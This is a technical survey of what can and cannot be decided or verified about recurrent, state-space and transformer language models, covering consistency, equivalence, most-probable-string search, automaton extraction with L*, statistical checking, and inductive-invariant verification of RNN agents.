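The model is consistent exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm for consistency would solve the halting problem. Even a rough estimate of the total probability would show whether the machine halts, because the total is either about 0.14 or exactly 1.

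The same model shows that no algorithm can decide whether any string has a probability above a given number c. If the machine never halts, no string's probability exceeds the first stopping probability, so every string has a probability below 0.12. If the machine halts, the string of 3T + 5 a's has a probability of at least 0.25, because the model reaches the end of this string with a probability of at least 0.86 × 0.59 and then stops with probability 1/2. (Chen and colleagues print the length as 3T − 5, but their formulas give 3T + 5.)

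We can make the gap much wider by multiplying both logits by 10 and then adding 5 to the stop logit. Every string then has a probability below one in a million if the machine never halts, while one string has a probability above 0.98 if it does. No algorithm can tell these cases apart for every machine.

*On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2023) compares RNN language models with probabilistic Turing machines, which choose some of their steps at random. In this comparison, the total probability that a model assigns to finite strings corresponds to a machine's probability of halting. An algorithm can approach this total from below by adding up the probabilities of more and more strings, but in general it cannot determine how far the sum is from the total.

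The same difficulty arises in other models. Cotterell and colleagues prove that consistency is undecidable for probabilistic automata with two stacks. *Stochastic Languages at Sub-stochastic Cost* (2025) proves that it is undecidable whether a cost register automaton, which updates a fixed set of numbers as it reads a string, defines a probability distribution. To recover decidability, the paper studies automata whose updates are linear functions plus constants.

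### Do two models give the same probabilities?

For equivalence, Chen and colleagues use the same simulation with simpler outputs. The logit for a is always 0, and the stop logit is the halting signal. If the machine never halts, the model stops with probability 1/2 at every step, like the simplest model above. If the machine halts, the stopping probability rises to 0.731 at step T. This model is therefore equivalent to the simplest model exactly when the machine never halts.

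This also makes minimisation undecidable. No algorithm can always determine whether some RNN with at most n hidden units gives every string the same probability as a given RNN. A model with no hidden units has the same next-token probabilities at every step, so such a model can replace the simulating model exactly when the machine never halts.

Both models in this proof stop with probability at least 1/2 at every step, so equivalence and minimisation are undecidable even for models known to be consistent. However, the two models may differ very little. If the machine halts after 100 steps, they agree on all strings of fewer than 100 letters, and all longer strings together have probability 2^−100, or about 10^−30.

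For any two consistent models, an algorithm can compute the total difference between their string probabilities as accurately as required. It lists strings until they account for all but ε of each model's probability, then adds up the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each string. The remaining strings can add at most 2ε to the total. This method can prove that two models differ, or that they differ by less than one in a billion, but not that they are identical. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) describes approximate tests with probabilistic guarantees and the search for decidable subclasses as the two main responses to undecidable equivalence.

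The undecidability of equivalence also limits guarantees about learning from short examples. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) studies how long training examples must be before a learner is guaranteed to identify the right language. It proves that this length has a computable upper bound if and only if equivalence is decidable. With such a bound, one could decide equivalence by comparing two models on every input up to that length.

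### Finding the most probable string

If a model is known to be consistent, an algorithm can decide whether some string has a probability above c. Chen and colleagues list the strings one by one and add up their probabilities. If they find a string with a probability above c, the answer is yes. Once the total exceeds 1 − c, the remaining strings have a combined probability below c, so none of them can exceed c and the answer is no.

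For the model in the table with T = 2 and c = 0.25, the algorithm answers yes when it reaches the string of 11 a's. For c = 0.3, it answers no at the same point, because the strings listed so far have a total probability of 0.74, which is more than 1 − c = 0.7. If the machine never halted, the total would never exceed about 0.14, and the algorithm would run forever for c = 0.3. The algorithm therefore relies on the model being consistent, which no algorithm can check in general.

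No computable function of a consistent RNN's size bounds the length of its most probable string. In the construction, this string is longer than the running time of the simulated machine, which has no computable bound either. The five-state machine runs for T steps, about 47 million, and its string has 3T + 5 = 141,530,615 letters.

A better search avoids listing most of the strings by discarding every prefix whose probability is not above c. This loses no string with a probability above c, because a string is never more probable than its prefixes. Fewer than 1/c prefixes of each length remain, so with c = 0.01 the search keeps fewer than 100 at a time. In a consistent model, the search must eventually run out of prefixes. Otherwise, some prefix could be extended forever with its probability staying above c, and the model would have a positive chance of never stopping.

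This search is slow when c is tiny, as it usually has to be for text. A sentence of 50 tokens, each with probability 1/4, has a probability of about 10^−30, so the search might have to keep up to 10^30 prefixes.

Chen and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, even for consistent RNNs, when the string's length is limited to a polynomial in the model's size. The proof is a reduction from 0-1 integer programming. The model generates n bits, each almost equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then stops with probability (d + 1)/(k + 2) if the bits satisfy d of the k constraints. At all other steps, it almost never stops.

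For the constraints x + y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ 1, the strings 01 and 10 satisfy both, so each has a probability of about 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.19. The strings 00 and 11 satisfy only one, so each has about 1/4 × 2/4 = 0.125. Finding the most probable string therefore solves the constraints if they have a solution. The problem is also APX-hard, which means that unless P = NP, there is some percentage such that no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within it of the highest probability.

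Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, extend the NP-hardness result to a broad class of models that generate text one token at a time. They assume only that the model has a short description and that a program can compute each next-token probability exactly in polynomial time. Given a logical formula with m variables, they construct a model that generates m random bits as values for the variables. If the values make the formula true, the model stops. Otherwise it adds one of two symbols, each with probability 1/2, and stops. A string that makes the formula true has probability 2^−m, and any other string has half that probability.

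The same model shows how hard it is to calculate the risk that a language model breaks a rule. If the two extra symbols are forbidden, the probability of breaking the rule is the fraction of assignments that make the formula false. Computing this fraction exactly requires counting the formula's solutions, which is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a program can check in polynomial time. Pachet and Roy prove the corresponding result for the total probability of all strings of a given length. They note that such calculations are easy for models with a small, finite set of states.

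Random testing can still estimate the risk. About 26,500 generated strings give an estimate within one percentage point of the true value with 99% confidence, but if the risk were one in a million, a sample of that size would probably contain no violations.

### What a bound on the logits changes

Suppose every logit lies between −M and M. The stopping probability is lowest when the stop logit is −M and all others are M, so it is always at least

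e^(−M) / (e^(−M) + |Σ| e^M) = 1/(1 + |Σ| e^(2M))

where |Σ| is the number of tokens. Call this number ε. The chance of still running after n steps is at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches 0, so every such model is consistent.

For M = 5 and 50,000 tokens, ε is about 9 × 10^−10. The model is certain to stop, but this argument guarantees only that its average output is at most about 1.1 billion tokens. The bound also limits the search for a probable string, because no string with probability above c can have more than ln(1/c)/ε tokens. For c = 0.01, that limit is about 5 billion tokens.

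Cotterell et al. and Du et al. note that RNNs with bounded activation functions, such as tanh and sigmoid, are always consistent. LSTMs are too, because they compute their logits from an output that stays between −1 and 1, even if the values in their memory cells grow without limit. According to *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020), layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, also keeps the hidden state bounded.

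Du and colleagues prove that a model is consistent even if its logits grow, as long as no token's logit exceeds the stop logit by more than log t at any step t. The stopping probability at step t is then at least 1/(1 + |Σ| t), and these lower bounds sum to infinity over t. Their counting RNN breaks this condition because the gap between its logits at step t is t.

They also prove that transformers with a fixed number of layers are always consistent, because attention averages vectors, which keeps them in a bounded region. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) notes that this seems to conflict with proofs that transformers can simulate Turing machines, which may run forever. The theorem assumes continuous functions, bounded inputs and a softmax that never gives the stop symbol probability 0, so a transformer that simulates an endless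 run must violate at least one of these assumptions. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) makes consistency part of the definition of a language model by requiring the probabilities of every prefix's possible continuations to add up to 1.

Du and colleagues' counting RNN is also a state-space model (SSM), because its ReLU never receives a negative number. SSM language models can therefore be inconsistent. None of the papers discussed here settles whether consistency is decidable for SSMs. Alsmann and Lange study only satisfiability, but their construction is enough to prove that consistency is undecidable in exact arithmetic.

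The proof extends an existing SSM that checks whether a word describes a halting run of a Minsky machine. One added layer remembers whether the model has ever accepted a prefix, and another counts the number m of letters since then. The stop logit is −m and all other logits are 0. If the machine never halts, m stays at 0 and the model stops with the same positive probability at every step, so it eventually stops with probability 1 and is consistent. If the machine halts, the model has a positive probability of generating the description of its run. After that, the stopping probability shrinks so fast that the model has a positive probability of never stopping, so it is inconsistent. All the gates are constant and diagonal, so consistency is undecidable for both time-invariant and diagonal SSMs.

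This model's logits must be unbounded. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) gives the equations for a Mamba language model whose logits are a linear function of the last layer's vector, and leaves out layer normalisation for simplicity. The omission matters because normalising this vector just before computing the logits would keep them bounded and guarantee consistency.

A bound on the logits does not make equivalence or minimisation decidable. In Chen and colleagues' proof for those problems, the logits are always 0 or 1. For ReLU RNNs in exact arithmetic, the results are:

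| Question | Any model | Known to be consistent | Logits within a known bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it consistent? | Undecidable | Yes | Yes |
| Does any string have a probability above c? | Undecidable | Decidable, with no computable length bound | Decidable, with a computable length bound |
| Are two models equivalent? | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Would fewer hidden units be enough? | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

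**Rounding.** The guarantee of consistency can fail in fixed-width arithmetic. The smallest positive number in the common 16-bit format is about 6 × 10^−8, so a stopping probability of 9 × 10^−10 rounds to 0. A model can then enter states from which it can never stop. In an example from Du and colleagues, at the start and after each *a*, a model generates *a* with probability 0.7, *b* with probability 0.2 or the stop symbol with probability 0.1. After a *b*, it generates only *b*'s, so its finite strings have a total probability of 0.1/(1 − 0.7) = 1/3.

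Consistency is decidable for models with finitely many hidden states, because such a model is consistent exactly when it can still stop from every state it can reach. The search through hidden states used for satisfiability can check this. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) proves that RNN language models with a step function in place of ReLU are equivalent to deterministic probabilistic automata, so the same test applies to them.

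### Stopping also depends on how the program picks tokens

Programs often choose tokens from only part of the model's distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable ones. Suppose a model always gives the letter *a* probability 0.6 and the stop symbol probability 0.4. Sampling from the full distribution stops with probability 1, so the model is consistent, and its strings have 1.5 letters on average, but greedy decoding picks *a* forever. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* proves that a consistent RNN can run forever with probability 1 even if the program excludes only the least probable token at each step.

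Whether greedy decoding ever stops is undecidable, even for models with bounded logits. To prove this, we can reuse the simulating RNN, with the logit for a fixed at 0 and the stop logit set to 1 when the machine halts and −1 at every other step. Greedy decoding then stops exactly when the machine halts, whereas ordinary sampling stops with probability at least about 0.27 at each step.

One remedy is to change the model so that it eventually stops generating text, no matter which of these methods the program uses. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) describes an earlier design by Sean Welleck and colleagues, the self-terminating language model. They proved that it cannot run forever under beam search, which keeps several of the most probable prefixes at each step, or under any method that samples from only some of the tokens.

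## Can an automaton extracted from a network be checked against it?

Most questions that no algorithm can settle for a recurrent network are easy to answer for a finite automaton. A search through the automaton's states shows whether it accepts any word, and polynomial-time algorithms decide whether two deterministic automata are equivalent or whether one satisfies a given rule. People can also read a small automaton as a diagram. Interpretability researchers therefore try to replace a trained RNN with an automaton that behaves the same way. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* describes the goal as a compiler that turns a network's weights into a symbolic program, which engineers could debug with ordinary tools. But a proof about the automaton applies to the network only if the two agree, so their agreement must also be checked.

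### Grouping the hidden states

The oldest method, from the early 1990s, runs the network on many words, records the hidden states, and treats each cluster of nearby states as one state of an automaton. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), this worked very well for networks trained on small artificial languages. The paper also cites Casey's 1996 theorem that an RNN must organise its hidden states to match a regular language's automaton if it robustly learns that language. The theorem doesn't help verify a network, because it assumes the network has learned the language.

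If two words lead a network to exactly the same hidden state, they can share one state in the automaton, because the network will give the same output for both after any continuation. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses this rule to extract an automaton from a network that tracks whether the number of ones so far in its input is odd. If exact merging leaves finitely many states, the automaton is provably equivalent to the network. This proof fails if the method also merges states that are only close, because later letters may magnify the difference between them.

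### Learning an automaton by querying the network

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) avoids choosing the clusters in advance by using L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown regular language from a teacher. L* uses membership queries, which check whether a given word is in the language, and equivalence queries, which check whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher must return a word on which it is wrong.

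If the teacher's answers are correct, L* finds the smallest automaton for the language in polynomially many steps. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the algorithm is correct. In extraction, the network serves as the teacher. Running it on a word answers a membership query, but equivalence queries have no such simple method.

Take the one-unit RNN from the first section, h_t = ReLU(h_{t-1} ± 1), which adds 1 for a, subtracts 1 for b, and accepts if h = 0. L* begins with five membership queries:

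| Word | h | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | Yes |
| a | 1 | No |
| b | 0 | Yes |
| aa | 2 | No |
| ab | 0 | Yes |

These answers fit a two-state automaton in which b always leads to the accepting state and a to the rejecting one. It accepts the empty word and every word that ends in b. The automaton and the network agree on all words of up to two letters and on seven of the eight three-letter words. They disagree on aab, which the automaton accepts and the network rejects because h is still 1.

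From this counterexample, L* learns that a and aa behave differently when b follows, so it gives them separate states. The new automaton has one state for h = 0, one for h = 1 and one for all larger values. It rejects aab but wrongly accepts aaabb. An automaton with four states fails on aaaabbb, and the pattern continues as states are added. The network's language is not regular, so L* would never finish if its equivalence queries were answered correctly.

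Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries approximately, by comparing the proposed automaton with a second one built from the network's hidden states. They divide these states into cells, starting with one cell that contains them all. They then explore the network and the proposed automaton in parallel, one letter at a time, but continue from only one hidden state per cell.

If the network and the automaton give different answers on an explored word, that word is a counterexample. When two words reach the same cell but different states of the automaton, Weiss and colleagues add the same ending to both, chosen so that the automaton accepts one extended word and rejects the other. They then run the network on both extended words. If its answer differs from the automaton's on either one, that word is a counterexample. Otherwise the cell was too coarse, and they split it.

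Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has processed it. However, Weiss and colleagues state that their method's approval of an automaton does not guarantee equivalence. For example, the method would split the one-unit network's hidden states at 1/2, into one cell for h = 0 and another for h ≥ 1. After exploring a, it finds that aa leads to the same cell, so it does not continue from aa and never tries aab. It therefore approves the incorrect two-state automaton. To make this less likely in larger networks, Weiss and colleagues make the first split along up to ten coordinates at once.

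In their experiments, the method recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds each. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata. In 36 cases, the method extracted an automaton for exactly the language used in training. In one case, it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. An older method that divides each coordinate into two equal intervals often produced over 60,000 states and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

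The method can also expose mistakes in a network even when it fails to produce a useful automaton. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it scored 100% on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, their method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. After about three minutes, L* proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training examples was close to chance.

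### Why no algorithm can always confirm a match

A program can compare a network with an automaton one word at a time, and it will eventually find a difference if there is one. But in exact arithmetic, no algorithm can always confirm that an RNN or SSM is equivalent to a given automaton. Even confirming equivalence to the automaton that rejects every word requires deciding whether the network accepts any word, which is undecidable. In fixed-width arithmetic, the network is itself a huge finite automaton, so equivalence is decidable, though the search may take far too long.

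Marzouk and de la Higuera prove the same limit for language models. They adapt Chen and colleagues' proof for two RNNs by replacing the second RNN with a one-state automaton. Equivalence with a probabilistic or weighted automaton is therefore undecidable, even if the automaton has only one state. Equivalence on strings of up to m letters, with m written in binary, is decidable but EXPTIME-hard.

It is also undecidable whether a given regular language contains any string to which an RNN gives a probability above a cut-off c. The language could be, for example, all strings that contain a forbidden word. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove undecidability by taking the language of all strings, which turns the question into one that Chen and colleagues had already proved undecidable.

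They leave open whether an algorithm can decide if a given automaton accepts exactly the strings whose probability is above the cut-off c. The same result by Chen and colleagues shows that no algorithm can, because if the automaton accepts nothing, the algorithm would have to decide whether any string is above the cut-off. A correct automaton always exists, since fewer than 1/c strings can have a probability above c and every finite set of strings has an automaton that accepts exactly that set, but it is difficult to find out which strings are in the set.

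For consistent models, an algorithm can approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that the RNN and the automaton assign to the same string. The algorithm lists strings until the remaining ones are too improbable to matter, as in the search for a probable string.

Checking an automaton against a network can take a long time. Finding the largest difference between the probabilities they give the same string is NP-hard, even if the strings have a limited length. In one version of Marzouk and de la Higuera's proof, the RNN generates 0 and 1 with probability 0.4 each and stops with probability 0.2. The automaton picks one clause of a 3SAT formula at random and generates bits with the same probabilities. After one bit for each variable, it stops with probability 0.8 if the bits satisfy its clause, and 0.2 otherwise. With three variables and two clauses, the two models' probabilities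 for a three-bit string differ by 0.0384 if the bits satisfy both clauses, and by 0.0192 if they satisfy one. Finding the largest difference therefore shows whether the formula has a solution.

The RNN in this proof has no memory, so the hardness comes entirely from the automaton's hidden choice of clause. The problem would still be hard with only deterministic automata, because an RNN can count the satisfied clauses itself, much as in Chen and colleagues' proof about the most probable string.

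### What random testing supports

Random testing can bound how often a network and an automaton disagree. If they disagree on a random word with probability ε, then m independent words all miss the disagreement with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Setting this limit equal to δ gives

ε = ln(1/δ) / m

If the network and the automaton agree on m random words, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that they disagree on another random word is at most ε. For 100,000 words and δ = 0.001, this bound is about 0.00007.

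L* tests one automaton after another and stops at the first that passes, so each extra round is another chance for a bad automaton to pass by luck. *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) therefore uses larger samples in later rounds, with (i/ε) ln(2/δ) words in round i. With ε = δ = 0.001, that is 7,601 words in the first round and about 76,000 in the tenth.

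The bound applies only to the distribution the test words are drawn from, and doesn't guarantee that the automaton is right about any particular rare word. Suppose the sampler picks a and b with equal probability and stops with probability 1/10 at each step. In the earlier example, L* would eventually propose an automaton with 30 states, which treats all values of h from 29 upwards as the same. It can disagree with the network only on words that bring h to 30, which have a total probability of about 1.3 in a million. A test with 100,000 words therefore has at least an 87% chance of finding no disagreement. But the automaton is wrong about infinitely many words, including 30 a's followed by 29 b's, and anyone who knows how the network works can construct one.

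### Checking a rule instead of the whole network

To verify one rule, the automaton does not have to match the network everywhere. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, use the automaton as a surrogate, or stand-in, and correct it only when necessary:

1. L* proposes an automaton, and a standard algorithm checks whether it obeys the rule.
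2. If the automaton accepts a forbidden word, they run the network on that word. If the network accepts it too, the network breaks the rule. If not, the automaton is wrong, and L* uses the word to correct it.
3. If the automaton obeys the rule, they test random words, looking for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. L* uses any such word to correct the automaton. If the test finds none, they report that the network obeys the rule.

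With the one-unit network and its two-state automaton, three rules lead to three different outcomes:

| The network must reject all words that | Automaton | Network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| begin with b | Accepts b | Accepts b | The network breaks the rule |
| have exactly two a's and one b | Accepts aab | Rejects aab | L* proposes a three-state automaton |
| end in a | Rejects all of them | Passes the random test | The method reports that the network obeys the rule |

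In the last case, the automaton is still wrong about aab, but this does no harm because it accepts every word that the network accepts. If every word the automaton accepts satisfies a rule, then every word the network accepts does too.

A reported violation proves that the network breaks the rule, because the network has accepted a forbidden word. A report that the network obeys the rule means only that, with high confidence, a random word is unlikely to be a forbidden one that the network accepts. The check of the automaton against the rule is exact, but only random tests support the claim that the automaton accepts every word the network does.

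Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this method with plain random testing and with extracting a complete automaton before checking the rule. They trained 30 LSTMs on random automata with up to 30 states and checked 138 rules, with a limit of ten minutes per rule:

| Method | Average time | Violations found | Average length of violating word | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
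| Extract first, then check | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method was the fastest, and its counterexamples were about ten times shorter than those from random testing. However, random testing found violations of 13 more rules, so the networks broke at least 13 of the 29 rules for which the property-directed method found no violation.

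The choice of test words also affects how many violations the method finds. In a separate comparison with a five-minute limit, it found 109 when it generated test words from the proposed automaton and 94 when it picked letters at random.

An automaton can also help find many mistakes from one. In one case, the network wrongly accepted abcee, and the letters abce formed a loop in the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated abce up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted all 100 words. For 81 of the 109 violations, they found a loop that gave further violations at more than 20 of the 100 repetition counts they tried. They did not prove that any of these patterns continues forever.

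Mayr and colleagues use L* to learn directly the set of words that the network accepts but the rule forbids. A single positive answer to a membership query then proves a violation. If L* ends with an automaton that accepts nothing and passes the random test, this is again only statistical evidence that the network obeys the rule. The rule can be any program that classifies words, even another neural network.

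They tested this on a network that classifies computer logs as normal or abnormal. On 33,600 test logs, the network had not classified any abnormal log as normal. They checked the rule that it should never classify a log as normal if the log contains any of 12 symbols that appeared only in abnormal logs. The method found violations in every run, on average within six seconds.

In another experiment, on a network trained on event sequences from a cruise controller, extracting an automaton before checking the rule gave misleading results. Of the seven extractions that finished, five produced automata that broke the rule. Mayr and colleagues then generated two million sequences, but none confirmed any of these violations in the network. Their direct method found no violation either.

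### State-space models and other recent architectures

L* only needs to run the model, so both it and the statistical guarantees apply to SSMs without changes. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) instead uses learned automata to give SSMs a better starting point for training.

For models with linear recurrences, a weighted automaton is often a more natural surrogate. A single linear layer is already a weighted automaton, so an algorithm can check it exactly against another weighted automaton in polynomial time. This does not extend to deeper models. Merrill and colleagues show how to turn a weighted automaton into a four-layer DeltaNet, but not how to turn a given DeltaNet into an automaton. If a DeltaNet accepts a word when its output is positive, no algorithm can decide in exact arithmetic whether it is equivalent to an automaton that accepts nothing, because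 this requires deciding whether its output is ever positive, which is undecidable.

Large alphabets are another obstacle, since L* must test every letter from every state it finds. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract automata from RNNs whose alphabets are very large or infinite. Their method is passive, meaning it learns from a fixed set of examples instead of choosing its own queries.

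*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) extends extraction to a one-layer transformer. It first rewrites attention as an RNN that keeps two running sums, one of the attention weights and one of the vectors multiplied by those weights. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the exact attention output at the final position. It then uses spectral learning to approximate this RNN with a weighted automaton.

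Spectral learning uses a table with a row for each prefix u and a column for each suffix v. The entry in row u and column v is the model's output on the word uv. The rank of the full, infinite table, which is the number of linearly independent rows, equals the number of states a weighted automaton needs to compute the same outputs. If the model outputs the number of a's minus the number of b's, each entry is the output for u plus the output for v, so the table has rank 2, which matches the two-state automaton in the first section.

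If no weighted automaton computes the model's output exactly, the rank is infinite and the method can only approximate the output. A property proved for the automaton is then guaranteed to hold for the transformer only if someone can also bound the approximation error on words of every length.

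## How can a tool still prove a property for inputs of any length?

No algorithm can verify every recurrent network in exact arithmetic, but a tool can still prove that a particular network is safe. The simplest tools check all inputs of a fixed length. To cover every length, a tool needs an argument that holds after any number of steps.

A network with one coordinate is enough to show the difference:

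h_t = h_{t-1}/2 + x_t, with h_0 = 0 and every input x_t between 0 and 1

The claim to prove is that h never exceeds 2.

### Unrolling the network

Three steps of this network compute h_3 = x_1/4 + x_2/2 + x_3, a function of three inputs. In general, T steps of an RNN are equivalent to a feed-forward network T times as deep that repeats the same weights at every step, so a solver for feed-forward networks can check them. In the example, the largest possible value after T steps is 2 − 2^(1−T), so the solver would confirm the claim for T = 3, where the maximum is 1.75. That result does not cover T = 4, which needs a new and larger check.

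Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, apply unrolling to RNNs that choose actions in a simulated environment. They translate the unrolled network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a list of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. If x lies between −M and M, the standard translation of y = ReLU(x) is

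y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x + M(1 − δ), y ≤ Mδ, with δ = 0 or 1

Setting δ = 1 forces y = x, and δ = 0 forces y = 0, so each ReLU adds one yes-or-no choice per step. Sixteen units over eight steps give 128 choices and therefore 2^128 combinations, although a good solver rules out most of them without trying them.

Akintunde and colleagues tested an RNN with 16 units meant to keep a pendulum upright. The agent chooses each action from everything it has observed, so their program contains a separate unrolled network for every step. In the better of their two versions, the number of variables rose from 273 for one step to 4,970 for eight, and the solver took at most 32 seconds. The solver also found a fault in which the network, starting with the pendulum upright, pushed it to the left three times in a row and let it fall.

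Larger networks are much harder to verify. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) ran the same method on an RNN with two layers of 32 units that lands a simulated spacecraft. One step took about 23 seconds, five steps took over two hours, and six steps exceeded the 10,000-second limit.

A verification method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can always determine whether a property holds. Unrolling is sound and complete, but only for the chosen number of steps.

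### Sets that no step can leave

An inductive invariant is a set of states that meets three conditions:

- It contains every starting state.
- Every allowed step from a state in the set leads to another state in the set.
- It contains no bad state.

If such a set exists, the network can never reach a bad state, however long the input. In the example, the interval [0, 2] works. It contains the starting value, 0. If h is between 0 and 2 and x is between 0 and 1, then h/2 + x is also between 0 and 2. Checking this single step proves that h never exceeds 2 on inputs of any length.

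Most other intervals fail. A step can take the state out of [0, 1.9], because 1.9/2 + 1 = 1.95. The interval [0, 3] contains bad states, even though no step can leave it.

One way to search for an invariant is to begin with the starting state and keep adding the states the network can reach. This gives [0, 1], [0, 1.5], [0, 1.75] and so on, and the interval never stops growing. Another way is to begin with a large interval and repeatedly replace it with the set of states reachable from it in one step. Starting from [0, 10], this gives [0, 6], [0, 4], [0, 3] and, after seven steps, [0, 2.0625]. That is enough to prove that h never exceeds 2.1, provided the first few steps are checked separately, but the interval never shrinks all the way to [0, 2]. Solving u = u/2 + 1 gives the upper end, 2, immediately. For larger networks, finding an invariant is usually the hard part.

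### Fixing the shape of the invariant in advance

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, look only for invariants stating that, before step t, the value stored in a unit is at most α(t − 1) for some number α, with a similar lower bound. To test a value of α, they build a feed-forward network that performs a single step, with the stored value and the time t as extra inputs. A solver checks whether the bound at time t implies the bound at time t + 1, and whether the bound rules out a bad output. If the first check fails, α is too small, and if only the second fails, α is too large, so for a network with one memory unit they can find α by binary search.

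Their example is v_t = ReLU(v_{t-1} + x_t), with inputs between −3 and 3, and the question is whether v can reach 16 within five steps. The value α = 3 passes both checks because 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so v is at most 15 after five steps.

These bounds grow with time, so every proof still needs a limit on the number of steps. For h_t = h_{t-1}/2 + x_t, the best choice is α = 1, which gives h_t ≤ (t − 1)/2 + 1. This bound proves that h stays at or below 2 for the first three steps, but it rises to 50.5 by step 100.

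When a layer has several memory units, the bounds also depend on one another. In another of their examples, two units with stored values m1 and m2 compute ReLU(m1 + m2 − x) and ReLU(−m1 + m2 + x), again with inputs between −3 and 3. The second unit can reach 3 after one step, so its α must be at least 3. To carry the first unit's bound from t to t + 1, its α must then be at least 3t, so no single value works for all times. Jacoby and colleagues use a MILP solver to find α values that work together up to the time limit.

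They tested six speaker-recognition networks, each with about 220 neurons, on inputs of 2 to 20 steps. They checked whether changing each input number by up to 0.01 could raise the second most likely speaker above the most likely one. They proved that it could not in 1,919 of 2,850 cases, in a median of 5.4 seconds. The other 931 cases remain open, because either the network is vulnerable or the bounds are too crude to prove that it isn't. Proofs became rarer as the maximum number of steps grew. On a smaller network, checking up to 180 steps took 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours.

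Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, search for invariants that do not grow with time. Their seven-unit RNN imitates people who judge whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right, in trials that last 110 steps. They represent sets of states as polytopes (regions with flat faces). To find an invariant, they compute where one step takes a polytope, then move the polytope's faces outwards until it contains the result. They repeat this until no step leaves the polytope or the polytope touches the unsafe region.

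Zhang and colleagues checked whether the network always chose the correct direction for each of 30 ranges of input. Within the time limit, their method settled 27 ranges with invariants and 23 without them. The method with invariants failed on the other three because the polytopes had about 100,000 faces after only 15 steps. An existing tool settled those three in about half a second using star sets. A star set describes a region by a centre, a list of directions and linear limits on how far to go in each direction, so it does not need a list of faces. However, the exact version of that tool settled only 19 of the 30 ranges. Zhang and colleagues note that their results are sensitive to numerical errors in the software they use, although they consider these errors insignificant.

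### "Always" and "eventually"

An invariant proves that something bad never happens, but engineers also want to know that something good eventually happens, such as a pendulum swinging upright. Hosseini and colleagues handle both kinds of property, and combinations of them, written in linear temporal logic. The systems they study consist of one or more neural agents with memory in an environment that may be unpredictable.

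A property with a time limit is decidable. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) write each hidden state in terms of the previous one instead of unrolling the network again for every action, so the number of variables grows only linearly with the number of steps. Before running the MILP solver, they compute rough upper and lower bounds for every unit. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, the solver needs no binary variable for that ReLU. On the spacecraft network, ten steps took 396 to 553 seconds with these bounds and 1,392 to 2,241 seconds without them.

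Hosseini and colleagues prove that verification without a time limit is undecidable in general. Their tool therefore searches for evidence up to a chosen depth k:

| Property | Evidence that it holds | Evidence that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| p always holds | An invariant in which p holds everywhere | A run that breaks p within k steps |
| p eventually holds | Every run reaches p within k steps | A run that returns to an earlier state without reaching p, or an invariant that excludes p |

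A run that returns to an earlier state is called a lasso, because the system can repeat the loop forever. If the tool finds no evidence by depth k, it returns "unknown". This can happen even in a simple system. For example, if h starts at 1 and halves at each step, it never reaches 0 and never repeats a value, so there is no lasso to find.

The lasso algorithm as printed can report a lasso that doesn't exist. It reports one whenever the sets of states reachable at two different times overlap, but different runs might reach the shared state. Suppose x starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and grows by 1 at each step. The value 1 is possible both at the start and after one step, so the algorithm reports a lasso, even though no run repeats a value and every run eventually passes 10. A correct search has to require that a single run reach the same state at both times.

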